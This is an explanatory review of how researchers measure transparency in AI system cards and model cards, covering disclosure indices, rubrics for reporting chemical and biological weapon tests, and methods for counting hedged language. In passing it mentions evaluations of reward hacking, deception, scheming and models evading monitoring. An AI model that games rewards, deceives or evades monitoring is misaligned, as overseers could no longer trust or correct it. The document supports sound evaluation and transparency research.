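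The cleanest comparison would use the same companies and only the nine unchanged indicators. Wan and colleagues looked at how disclosures on these indicators had changed, but they give examples and no total. In their wider set of examples, AI21 Labs no longer gives the size of its training data, OpenAI no longer names its compute provider, and Meta gives the type of chip it used but not the number. Another example compares two system cards. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI described how it used reviewers and automated classifiers to catch misuse, and how it warned, suspended or banned users. Wan and colleagues found the o3 card "much more sparse" on the subject. These examples show that some companies stopped disclosing some information, but not how common this was, because the team chose them as illustrations.

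### Risks and safeguards in the index

Much of the index covers matters that developers rarely put in a system card, such as carbon emissions, data workers' pay and government contracts, so the scores by subject are more useful here than the totals. The table gives the share of indicators that five developers satisfied in 2025 on some subjects.

| Subject (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
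|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it acquired training data (12) | 25% | 8% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Computing power (9) | 0% | 0% | 11% | 22% | 11% |
| Capabilities (4) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Risks (5) | 60% | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 80% | 80% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Total score out of 100 | 46 | 35 | 41 | 31 | 14 |

Google's total is six points higher than OpenAI's. But on risks and safeguards, the core of a system card, OpenAI satisfied seven of the ten indicators and Google three. Someone who ranked the two companies' safety documents by their totals would get the order wrong. With only ten indicators, one disputed indicator changes a company's score by ten percentage points, so small differences in this score mean little.

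The results also bear on the obfuscation hypothesis. Of the 13 companies, 12 published tests of what their model can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help to sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits. That fits the idea that companies leave out unfavourable results, but a company that never ran a test gets the same zero on the index as one that hid a bad result. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know which tests the developer had run, perhaps from former employees or outside testers.

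No company published enough about train-test overlap, or how many of the test questions were already in the training data. If many were, a high score may show only that the model memorised the answers. An omission like this affects how much readers should trust the card's results, and no measure of the card's wording would detect it.

### Coverage in ordinary model cards

In *What's documented in AI?*, a 2024 study of 32,111 Hugging Face model cards, Weixin Liang and colleagues found that developers filled in the training section most consistently. The sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation were among those they filled in least. Readers of a typical card could therefore learn something about how the developer made the model, but often nothing about how well it worked or where it failed.

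Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, examined far fewer cards but used a finer scale, marking each of 11 topics in 100 Hugging Face cards as detailed, mentioned only or absent. More than 90 percent of the cards at least mentioned the model's architecture, computing requirements and evaluation metrics. About 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation, about 60 percent bias, and only about 20 percent interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. The sections on safety and bias were often superficial, so a yes-or-no count overstates how well the cards cover those topics.

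Their figure for evaluation looks much better than the one in Liang's study. This could reflect progress since 2024, but a sample of 100 is very small for a site with more than a million cards, and the result depends on which cards the researchers picked. The two groups also counted different things. A card that names a metric in passing includes something on evaluation metrics, even if its developer left the template's evaluation section empty.

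Headings are a poor guide to coverage. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they examined, including 97 for information about how to use the model, 52 for evaluation and 38 for training. A program that searched for one standard heading per topic would record many topics as missing that developers had covered under another name.

They also compared documents for five frontier models: Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5. The developers chose different subjects. For example, Meta covered Llama 4's environmental footprint, while Anthropic reported on reward hacking and Claude 4.5's welfare. A coverage score therefore depends heavily on which topics it checks for.

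Mamirov and colleagues built an automated system that searched the web for documentation on 50 models and had three language models vote on how complete it was. xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic scored around 80 percent. In the same month, the Stanford-led team gave Anthropic 46 out of 100 and xAI 14, the joint lowest score in its index.

Some of this disagreement may reflect real change, since the index covered the older Grok 3 and Claude 4. But the lists also weight topics differently. Mamirov and colleagues give 45 of their 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and 5 to hardware, software and energy combined. The index gives 10 points to its groups of indicators on risks and safeguards, and 9 to computing power and its environmental effects. A developer that writes a thorough safety report but discloses little about its data and computers will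 therefore score well on Mamirov and colleagues' list and badly on the index.

Weighting also affects which gaps look worst. Mamirov and colleagues report that models lost the most points on deception (148), hallucinations (124) and child safety (116). Each of these topics is worth 4 points, so the 50 models could lose at most 200 on any one of them, and they lost about three quarters of that on deception. Energy use is worth only 1 point, so even if no developer had published anything about it, the total loss would have been 50, too few to rank near the top.

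Automated scoring also introduces errors. Wan and colleagues tested a language model agent on the six companies that had not written reports. On average, for each company, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators and found information that people had not on 13. It did worst on upstream topics, which usually require reading a few documents closely, including model cards. It also returned irrelevant passages that looked relevant, which someone had to check. An automated search is cheap (Mamirov and colleagues spent less than three dollars on all 50 models), but a score of zero may only mean that the program didn't find the right page.

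### How coverage can fall while documents grow

Once a system card mentions a topic, writing more about it makes the card longer but doesn't increase coverage. Suppose one year's card has half a page on each of ten expected topics, and the next year's has two pages on each of seven of them. The card has grown from 5 pages to 14, but coverage has fallen from 100 percent to 70 percent.

Something similar seems to have happened on Hugging Face. Schölzel (2024), in *Model Card Analysis on the Hugging Face Hub*, followed the history of every model with at least three likes up to September 2023. Cards became longer from about mid-2023, but about 30 percent of models listed training data in the structured block at the top of the card, down from 40 percent in 2021 and 2022. The share with a section on risk, bias or safety rose from 10 percent to between 15 and 20 percent over three years, and only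 2 to 3 percent had anything on emissions.

Schölzel counted a risk section whenever a heading contained a word such as "risk", "bias" or "limitation", so even an empty section would count. Hugging Face released new templates and a tool for writing cards in December 2022, and he thinks these may have made the cards longer. They may also have added headings with little text beneath them. He found signs that developers rarely change a finished card. If so, the averages moved mainly because new people uploaded new models, much as the index average moved when new companies joined. His series can't show that any particular developer started writing more about fewer topics.

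Wan and colleagues found that the reports companies submit to the index had become wordier, largely because the index team now asks for answers that make sense without links to other documents. But some of the extra text only explains why there is no answer. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic gave the same sentence saying that the information was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information for 33 indicators, and Google for 30. Google sometimes gave reasons at length, arguing for example that exact figures on computing power could help competitors and, combined with other details, people with bad intentions.

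Openly refusing to disclose something is more honest than staying silent, because readers at least learn that the company considered the question. But a refusal earns no coverage point and makes the document longer. A study of system cards should probably record refusals separately, to distinguish a developer that declines to discuss thirty topics from one that ignores them.

An answer can become longer and less informative and still earn its point. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its Jurassic-2 model on "768 NVIDIA A100s and 2048 TPUv4s". Its 2025 answer, about a newer model, is five times as long. In it, the company named three kinds of chip and put the total at about 1,500, roughly 60 percent from Nvidia and 40 percent from Google, but didn't say how many of each Nvidia type it used. The change didn't affect the company's score.

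## Depth: how fully a disclosed evaluation is described

Detecting a change like AI21 Labs' vaguer answer about its chips takes a score for depth, which a reader assigns using a rubric.

Suppose two developers run the same biology test, and both their models score 62 percent. In Card X, the developer reports only the score. In Card Y, the developer adds that the test had 80 questions, that twelve biologists averaged 55 percent, and that only a score below 50 percent would have ruled out dangerous skills. Both cards get full credit for coverage, but only readers of Card Y can tell that the result is unfavourable, because the model beat the experts' average and scored too high to rule out dangerous skills.

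### Detail in reports on social impacts

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers published at the release of 186 models, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

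| Score | What the report contains | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing on the subject | |
| 1 | A vague mention | "We check our models for bias." |
| 2 | A concrete result with little about the method | "Our model scores 71% on a public bias test." |
| 3 | Enough about the method to understand the result | The same score, with the data, the metric, the design and the limits of the test |

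Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The developers' average appears to include evaluations published after release, such as OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, which came out a year and a half after the model. These later evaluations tended to be more detailed, and the release reports alone averaged about 0.56.

Much of the gap comes from coverage. A developer that skips a subject gets a 0 for it, whereas an outside paper on bias isn't marked down for ignoring carbon emissions. About two thirds of the release scores are zeros. Without them, the developers' average rises to about 1.7, so a little under half of the gap between release reports and outside evaluations is due to depth. The outside papers also had to be peer-reviewed to enter the study, and a paper devoted to one test has more room to describe its method than a document covering dozens.

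Reuel and colleagues also report that depth declined over time. The table combines their quarterly averages for release reports into years.

| Year | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environmental costs | All seven subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

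Scores for environmental costs fell sharply. The evidence of a decline on bias is weaker, partly because the average for the last quarter, 1.09 across 11 models, was the highest since early 2023. The mix of developers also changes each year, so comparisons within one developer are better evidence. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release. Reuel and colleagues found similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Anthropic's decline can't be in environmental costs, because all nine of its models scored 0 on that subject.

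Ten interviews provide some evidence of motive. One person at a for-profit company said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything." This is close to the obfuscation hypothesis, although it describes leaving information out rather than writing unclearly. The interview guide called for showing people charts of the trends before asking for explanations, so this person may have been guessing at other companies' reasons.

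The study leaves out tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons, which take up much of a frontier system card.

### STREAM, a checklist for biology and chemistry tests

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories.

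| Category | Criteria | What a reader should be able to find, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | The danger the test bears on, and a sample question |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions and who or what graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on, and the prompts and tools used |
| The model's performance | 3 | The average score, its margin of error and the number of runs |
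| Comparison performance | 5 | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | 5 | Which results would have changed the developer's conclusion |

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for instance by rewording prompts or giving it tools. It matters because a low score may show only that the testers didn't try very hard.

No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because three apply only if people graded the answers and three others only if a model did. A report gets partial credit on a criterion if it contains a stated minimum of information, and full credit if it contains all or most of a longer list. Developers can leave out details that might help an attacker and still get credit if an independent party has seen the details and vouches for them.

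STREAM rates the reporting, not the test itself. A developer could score well by fully describing an easy, badly designed test, though readers would at least be able to see that the test was poor.

### Three reports compared with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. They chose companies that already published a lot about these evaluations, so the results probably make the industry's reporting look better than it is.

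| Report | Criteria met at least partly |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 on one test of laboratory protocols; 8 of 22 on a set of long-form biology questions |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | At most 11 of 23 on any test |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | At most 5 of 19 on any test |

The developers often left out different details. All three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work. Google gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no margins of error. Reed and colleagues found that 16 of 23 criteria were at least partly met in at least one report. They apparently counted alternative criteria as one. Copying each other's best practices would therefore have improved all three reports. But none printed a sample question, described elicitation in full or specified which results would have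 overturned its conclusion.

The criterion on human comparison shows how much a missing detail can matter. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that the new model was somewhat better than those. Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from the papers describing the tests. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Readers of Google's report would not have known that the model was roughly at expert level.

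However, the added comparison is flawed because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. They had to pick every correct option, while Gemini had to pick only one. This exaggerates Gemini's lead, which is why STREAM also asks developers to describe any differences between the human and AI tests.

The choice of version also affected OpenAI's results. On the easier version, o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. When SecureBio, which created the test, ran the harder version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. OpenAI stated which version it had used, but a reader would have needed to know the test well to realise that the easier version could hide an improvement.

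In both cases the missing information made a worrying result harder to see, as the obfuscation hypothesis predicts. But Google's document was short and left out human scores on every test, and SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI had published its report, so neither case shows that a developer treated bad results differently from good ones. A better test would compare depth with results across many evaluations in the same card. Reed and colleagues scored each evaluation separately, so their data could be a starting point, but three reports are too few to settle the question.

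Nobody appears to have published a comparison of 2026 system cards using STREAM. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a broader reporting format and audits public evaluation reports, treats STREAM as earlier work to build on. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed but did not measure this.

Some recent reports include details that all three developers left incomplete in 2025. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, describes biology tests run at the model's highest reasoning effort, with up to 65,536 tokens (pieces of words) of output per call. The model answered knowledge questions in a single turn, without tools or worked examples, so the scores don't show what Beam could do with a search engine or laboratory software.

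### The Future of Life Institute's sheets

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute rated the detail in seven developers' reports on dangerous capabilities as high, moderate or minimal, and listed the relevant pages. The table shows four of the developers. The other three, DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI, had published nothing on any of the four subjects.

| Subject | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI, o3 | Meta, Llama 4 |
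|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | High, 16 pages | Moderate, 3 pages | Moderate, 4 pages | Minimal |
| Cyberattacks | High, 7 pages | High, 3 pages | Moderate, 8 pages | Minimal |
| Automating AI research | High, 13 pages | High, 3 pages | Moderate to high, 7 pages | None |
| Scheming and misalignment | High, 30 pages | High, 2 pages | High, 2 pages | None |

Page counts and depth don't closely match. On cyberattacks, Google got a higher depth label than OpenAI with fewer than half as many pages. Google had also published its cyber tests and described them in separate papers, which may have counted in its favour. As with total length, where a developer publishes its material affects the comparison.

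"High" is also a fairly generous label. Anthropic received it for biology and chemistry, even though Reed and colleagues found that the company at least partly met fewer than half of the applicable criteria on its best-reported test.

Depth on one subject also does not predict depth on another. On social impacts, Reuel and colleagues gave Google an average score of 1.30 and Meta 1.18, well above OpenAI's 0.74 and Anthropic's 0.51, although Anthropic has the best labels in the institute's table and Meta has the worst. The social-impact averages cover several years of releases, but a developer's overall depth score would clearly depend on which subjects the rubric included.

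The Future of Life Institute published another sheet in November 2025, covering eight developers. It again gave page spans and listed what each developer had disclosed about its methods, but it dropped the three labels. The new sheet is useful for tracking coverage. It shows, for example, that xAI published nothing about Grok 3 but reported biology, chemistry and cyber tests for Grok 4 on two pages. Without the labels, though, it can't show whether the reports had become more detailed since July.

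The 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, published in July, covers nine developers and uses evidence up to 3 June. One of its 37 indicators concerns how openly companies disclose their elicitation methods, but the seven reviewers gave letter grades only for whole domains. In risk assessment, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−, while Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) failed. That domain also includes outside testing and rewards for people who find flaws, so a company can earn a better grade without describing any test more fully. The institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice.

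### Whether scorers agree

Reuel and colleagues provide the best evidence on how often scorers agree. Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research scored the items, usually with one volunteer per item, but two people independently scored each item in a sample of 390. Their scores matched on 333 items (85 percent) and differed by more than one point on only 15.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one score is very common. Two thirds of the release scores were 0, so two people who gave out zeros at random at that rate would both choose 0 about 45 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha is a measure that corrects for this:

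alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The version used here also treats a disagreement between scores of 0 and 3 as worse than one between 2 and 3. Alpha was 0.83 for the later sources but only 0.75 for the release reports, which include the system cards. The disagreement seems to have come more from ambiguous passages than from differences in how strict the scorers were, so training the scorers would only partly solve it. This agreement is high enough to establish the large gap between developers and outsiders, but it would give less confidence in a change of a few tenths of a point between two versions of one card.

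For the STREAM comparison, two analysts usually worked separately, then met with a third to settle disagreements by discussion or, in a few cases, by majority vote. Only one analyst made the initial assessment of the Gemini report. The developers could then object. The procedure is careful, but the paper doesn't report how often the analysts disagreed at first, so it is hard to know whether another team would get the same scores. The institute keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential and lets them weight the indicators as they like, so outsiders can't check agreement there either.

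Two teams have disagreed about what the same report discloses. The institute's November sheet lists human and expert comparisons among the details Google disclosed about Gemini 2.5 Pro's biology tests, but Reed and colleagues found no human comparison. Google may have revised the report between the two reviews, but whether it includes a human comparison is a factual question that two careful readers should be able to settle.

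The three people who wrote the comparison had also helped write STREAM, but their judgment seems to have shifted on at least one point. In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues complain that developers modify tests without clearly explaining the changes, and cite OpenAI's rewriting of the laboratory-protocol test as an example. In the comparison, Reed and colleagues praise OpenAI for explaining that same change "very clearly".

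The standard's authors had therefore read at least some of these reports before they finished the criteria, and a rubric written with known gaps in mind will tend to detect those gaps. The developers could not have followed the standard because it did not yet exist. The low scores are still good evidence that readers lacked the information, but not that the developers were hiding it.

Scoring later cards with the same rubric would avoid the problem of hindsight, but developers could then write their cards to fit the rubric. They might add a sample question and a paragraph on graders without making the card easier to understand. *EvalCards* (2025), another proposal for standard reporting, recommends studying readers' comprehension along with the effort that reporting takes. To test depth scores this way, researchers would give some readers a high-scoring account of a test and others a low-scoring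 account of the same test, then check whether the first group understood the result better.

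## Hedging: counting uncertain language

A developer can describe a test in full and still leave readers unsure how firmly it asserts the result. "The model cannot help with this" and "we have seen no sign that the model can help with this" could follow from the same test, but the second is hedged and commits the developer to much less. Many hedges are single words that are easy to count, such as "may", "possibly" and "likely", but writers also use these words when they aren't expressing doubt.

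### Four uses of the same words

Linguists distinguish between kinds of modality, the meaning that words like "may" and "must" add to a sentence. As *SAGE (Subjectivity-Aware Generation Estimator)* (2026) explains, epistemic modality concerns how likely something is on the available evidence, while deontic modality concerns what the rules permit or require. A simple word count mixes the two, and in system cards it mixes at least four uses of these words.

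Some hedges report real uncertainty. In the card for o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, OpenAI warned that its risk tests gave only a lower bound on the danger. According to Samadi, the company explained that more prompting, further training, added tools or longer runs could reveal more capability. The "could" is justified because nobody had tried every prompt. The phrase "lower bound" is more useful because it indicates which way the error probably runs, but a typical hedge list would include neither of its words.

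Qualifiers can also limit the scope of a claim. In the July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic writes that the model is not more capable overall than its "most capable general-access model", Claude Fable 5. "General-access" restricts the comparison to models that Anthropic offers widely, which excludes Claude Mythos 5, but it expresses no doubt. Counting such words as hedges would penalise a developer for being exact, although a reader who overlooked the restriction could misunderstand the claim.

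"May" can also grant permission. The invented sentence "Approved researchers may request access to the full model" expresses no uncertainty. *Automatic Detection of Vague Words and Sentences in Privacy Policies* (Lebanoff and Liu, 2018) gives a similar example from website policies, which often state what users may post.

Finally, a writer can use a hedge to avoid a commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises a developer's statement that, if it determines that a system makes a catastrophe much more likely, "we may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The developer controls the shutdown, so "may" doesn't report a gap in its knowledge. It leaves the company free to do nothing. (The move from "must" to "may" between versions of a policy is a separate measurement.)

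Anthropic uses a similar "may" on its summary page for Claude Sonnet 5.5, where it writes that the training data mix "may also include user data from feedback or bug reports". Anthropic assembled the mix, so it should be able to find out whether it does. In its 2025 summary for Claude 4, Anthropic stated without hedging that it had trained the models on data from users who had opted in. The newer wording could be a standard paragraph that covers several models with different data. Lebanoff and Liu describe the same problem in privacy policies, where lawyers have to cover many practices at once and can't foresee every future use. That would make the hedge understandable, but readers still learn less from the newer page than from the 2025 summary.

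The wording alone rarely separates avoidance from real uncertainty. It depends on what the writer knew.

### Word lists

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count the words that appear on a list of uncertain terms. Accounting researchers often use the lists that Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published in *When Is a Liability Not a Liability?* (2011). They found that almost three quarters of the words that a general-purpose Harvard dictionary classed as negative, including "tax", "cost" and "liability", are not typically negative in financial writing. They therefore built new lists from company filings, including one of 285 words that express uncertainty and one of 27 "weak modal" words, such as "could", "might" and "possibly".

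Their lists would misclassify words in system cards for the same reason that the Harvard dictionary misclassified words in annual reports. The uncertainty list includes "risk", which makes sense for a company describing its future earnings, but risk is the subject of a system card. Every mention of Anthropic's Risk Report would count as uncertainty, and so would the sentence "This model poses a severe risk", which contains no hedge.

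According to a repost of the Financial Times article *How Anthropic may have talked itself* (2026), five in every 1,000 words in Anthropic's public statements that year related to risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 for OpenAI. These figures measure how much each company talked about these topics, but not how sure it was of its claims.

Researchers who study language model output have made shorter lists. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) uses twelve entries, including "might", "probably" and "unclear", and ignores a match if a negation such as "not" appears in the three words before it. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) counts four groups separately: modal words, first-person doubt ("I think"), contrasts ("however"), and limits on frequency or scope ("usually", "in some cases"). Separate groups are a good idea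 for system cards, because an increase in scope limits means something different from an increase in expressions of doubt.

The four-group method still counts "may" when it means permission and "could" when it means ability, not only when they express possibility. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* therefore treats its modal count as an upper bound, and argues that the error is harmless because the unwanted uses have no evident reason to cluster in the weaker answers it studied. In system cards they do have a reason to cluster, because permission comes up in passages on access and usage rules, and ability comes up in definitions of dangerous-capability thresholds, which describe what a model could help someone do. A developer that explained its thresholds more fully would therefore appear to hedge more.

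*Annotating Scientific Uncertainty* (Ningrum, Mayr and colleagues, 2025) provides data on how often such words appear in sentences that express no uncertainty. The researchers collected 975 sentences from 312 scientific articles, 880 of them by searching for words and phrases that earlier work had linked to uncertainty. Human annotators judged that only 434 of the 975 sentences expressed uncertainty. Even if all 434 were among the 880 found by searching, the other 446, just over half, contained a listed cue but expressed no uncertainty.

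Some of the misleading sentences mention a hypothesis and confirm it. A sentence that does express uncertainty may be reporting the doubts of earlier researchers, which Ningrum and colleagues label separately from the authors' own. Both problems would affect system cards. A card may include the sentence "We tested whether the model could evade monitoring" and give a firm answer in the next one. Cards also contain the words of outside testers and long transcripts of model output. Language models often produce phrases like "I think" and "perhaps", so a count that included the transcripts would partly measure the model's style.

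### Trained detectors

A trained detector learns from sentences that people have labelled, so it can take the surrounding words into account. Researchers usually grade it by its F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged sentences that are hedged) with recall (the share of hedged sentences it flags). A detector that scored 70 percent on both would have an F1 of 70 percent. It would miss three in ten hedged sentences, and three in ten of its flags would be wrong.

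*You Should Probably Read This* (Katerenchuk and Levitan, 2024) reports an F1 of about 70 on sentences from Wikipedia, which it describes as the best result on that collection. It reports that the best score on a collection of biology articles was already 86. Wikipedia's sentences are harder because they cover many subjects and include "weasel" phrases such as "some believe". A detector trained on biology papers might handle the laboratory results in a system card reasonably well but do worse on the passages where the developer justifies its decision. Testing this would require labelling a sample of system-card sentences.

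Ningrum and colleagues' own system, UnScientify, uses 89 hand-written patterns instead of a trained model. It agreed with the annotators on 81 percent of sentences, slightly more than the best trained model they tested. It found 96 percent of the sentences the annotators had marked as uncertain, but only 71 percent of its flags were correct. Those rates imply that it flagged about 60 percent of all sentences, while the annotators marked 45 percent. It also missed indirect wording, such as a remark that a study needed repeating with a larger sample, which is how developers often describe the limits of a test.

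If the detector overcounted by 15 points on both cards, the error would have little effect on a comparison between them. But the overcount could differ if the cards differ in subject matter or house style.

Asking a chatbot to label the sentences is easier, but it adds another source of error. Ningrum and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same 975 sentences three times, and its answers changed on 35 to 113 of them, depending on the prompt and settings. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may well be more consistent. Even so, anyone using one to count hedges should run it several times and report how much the totals vary.

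### How far people agree

Detectors and word lists both need checking against human judgements, and people often disagree about uncertain language. Lebanoff and Liu took 100 privacy policies and kept about 4,500 sentences that contained at least one of 40 cue words compiled by experts. Five crowd workers then rated each sentence from 1 (extremely clear) to 5 (extremely vague) and marked the vague terms. At least three of the five gave the same rating for 47 percent of sentences, and at least four did so for 12.5 percent.

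Agreement on individual words was no better. The researchers discarded words that only one worker had marked. At least three workers had marked 46 percent of the remaining words, and two had marked the rest. Lebanoff and Liu call this reasonable agreement for a hard task. They didn't calculate a chance-corrected score because, they argue, vagueness isn't a clear-cut category.

The workers marked 1,124 different terms, far more than the 40 on the experts' list. "May" came first, with 1,575 marks, followed by "personal information" with 465. "Personal information" is vague because it leaves open which information is meant, but a writer can use it without expressing any doubt, so it belongs under specificity. A study of system cards would need to ask annotators about doubt and vagueness separately, or they would probably mix the two as these workers did.

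Experts agree more when they judge single terms. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors' edits to medical notes drafted by AI systems that listen to appointments. The researchers merged two published lists of hedging terms into a lexicon of 536 terms, and three of them independently judged whether each term makes a statement more or less certain.

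| Effect on the statement | Terms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Less certain | 386 | "likely", "maybe" |
| Neutral | 104 | "conclusion", "atypical" |
| More certain | 46 | "definitely", "always" |

The judges' agreement was substantial, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.72. This measure corrects for chance much as Krippendorff's alpha does. But the judges found that 150 of the 536 terms, or 28 percent, did not make a statement less certain. Both lists came from research on hedging, so a system-card study that borrowed a published list and counted every match would include many words that aren't hedges.

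The lexicon also includes "or" and "if". Eight of the ten most common substitutions that Zhou and colleagues found in the doctors' edits involved one of these two words. A doctor who writes "viral or bacterial" in a medical note may be undecided about the diagnosis, but "chemical or biological weapons" can appear dozens of times in a system card without expressing any uncertainty.

### Hedge density

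A longer document will usually contain more hedges, so a fair comparison has to take length into account:

hedge density = number of hedges ÷ number of words × 1,000

Suppose a developer publishes a 20,000-word card about risk tests. For the next model, it repeats that text verbatim and adds 30,000 words of benchmark results, which need few hedges.

| | Words | Hedges | Hedges per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
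| Old card | 20,000 | 200 | 10 |
| New card, repeated risk tests | 20,000 | 200 | 10 |
| New card, added benchmarks | 30,000 | 90 | 3 |
| New card, total | 50,000 | 290 | 5.8 |

The number of hedges rises by 45 percent and the density falls by 42 percent, even though the developer has not changed its wording about risk. Someone could cite the count as evidence that the developer had become more cautious, or the density as evidence that it had become more confident. Densities are therefore most useful for comparing the same kind of passage in each card.

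Zhou and colleagues report that doctors added more hedges to the medical notes than they removed, with the total in rewritten text rising from 6,990 to 10,381. But the doctors also made the text longer. In the 9,891 sections that contained a hedge before or after the rewrite, the average length of the rewritten text rose from 12.75 words to 19.80, so the density fell slightly, from about 55 hedges per 1,000 words to 53. Across all 62,811 sections, including those with no hedges, it rose slightly, from about 29 to 30. The direction of the edits is stronger evidence that the doctors became less certain, since 3,440 sections moved towards uncertainty and 2,516 towards certainty.

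Some researchers report the share of sentences that contain a hedge, a measure that counts a sentence with one "may" the same as a sentence with four. As of 4 December 2026, nobody appears to have published either measure across frontier system cards. The closest published figure comes from *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (2026), which examines online tools that tell companies which duties the Act places on them. On average, 65 percent of the sentences in the tools' reports contained a hedge. The reports often failed to separate uncertainty due to missing facts from qualifications that the law requires. Legal advice is a different kind of writing, so this figure can't be used to estimate the share for a typical system card.

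### Three decisions about biology and chemistry

The sentences in which developers classify a model's biological and chemical risk are a good test of these methods because they are important and short enough to code by hand. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter "ASL-3" protections. In August 2025, OpenAI classified GPT-5 as "High", which it defines as able to give a novice meaningful help in causing severe biological harm. By the release of Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, Anthropic was using the labels CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with new ones.

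For each statement, the table compares a hand count of hedges with the number of matches to the twelve-entry list in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*.

| Model | Decision | What the developer says about the evidence | List matches | Hedges by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Release under ASL-3 | It "cannot rule out" that the model is over the threshold | 0 | 1 |
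| GPT-5 | Treat as High | It has no "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice in this way | 1 | 1, or 2 with "treat as" |
| Claude Opus 5 | Treat as CB-1 but not CB-2 | Nothing in the clause that states the decision | 0 | 0, or 1 with "treat as" |

The list's only match is "could" in OpenAI's statement, where the word describes the ability that defines the threshold and is not a hedge. The list misses the actual hedge, "do not have definitive evidence". It also misses "cannot rule out", which Zhou and colleagues give as a typical example of hedging.

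A count would also treat the two 2025 hedges as equal, although they weaken opposite claims. "Cannot rule out", in the Claude card, weakens the reassuring claim that the model is below the threshold, while "no definitive evidence", in the GPT-5 card, weakens the alarming claim that the model is above it. Both companies applied stronger safeguards, so the practical result was similar, but a useful coding scheme would record which kind of claim each hedge weakens.

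"Treat as" is difficult to code because it states firmly what the developer will do but leaves open what the model can do. Reasonable coders would disagree about whether to count it as a hedge, and each statement contains so few hedges that this decision changes the ranking.

The result also depends on whether the coder reads past the sentence that states the decision. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes an unhedged sentence in which Anthropic determines that Opus 4.5 does not cross either of two thresholds, but the next sentence begins with "However". *Claude Fable 5*, an online copy of the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives Anthropic's judgment that the model does not cross the CB-2 threshold, followed by Anthropic's comment that this is "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Coding only the decision sentence would understate the uncertainty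 in both cards.

Word lists also do badly on these follow-up sentences. The twelve-entry list includes "unclear" but not "less clear". The longer list from *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* counts "I think" as doubt, but companies write "we think". In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic calls the model's help to would-be weapon makers limited, "with uncertainty" about its extent. The twelve-entry list misses "uncertainty" because it matches "uncertain" only as a whole word. A researcher could fix these gaps after reading the cards, and probably should, but would then need to test the revised list on cards that weren't used to revise it.

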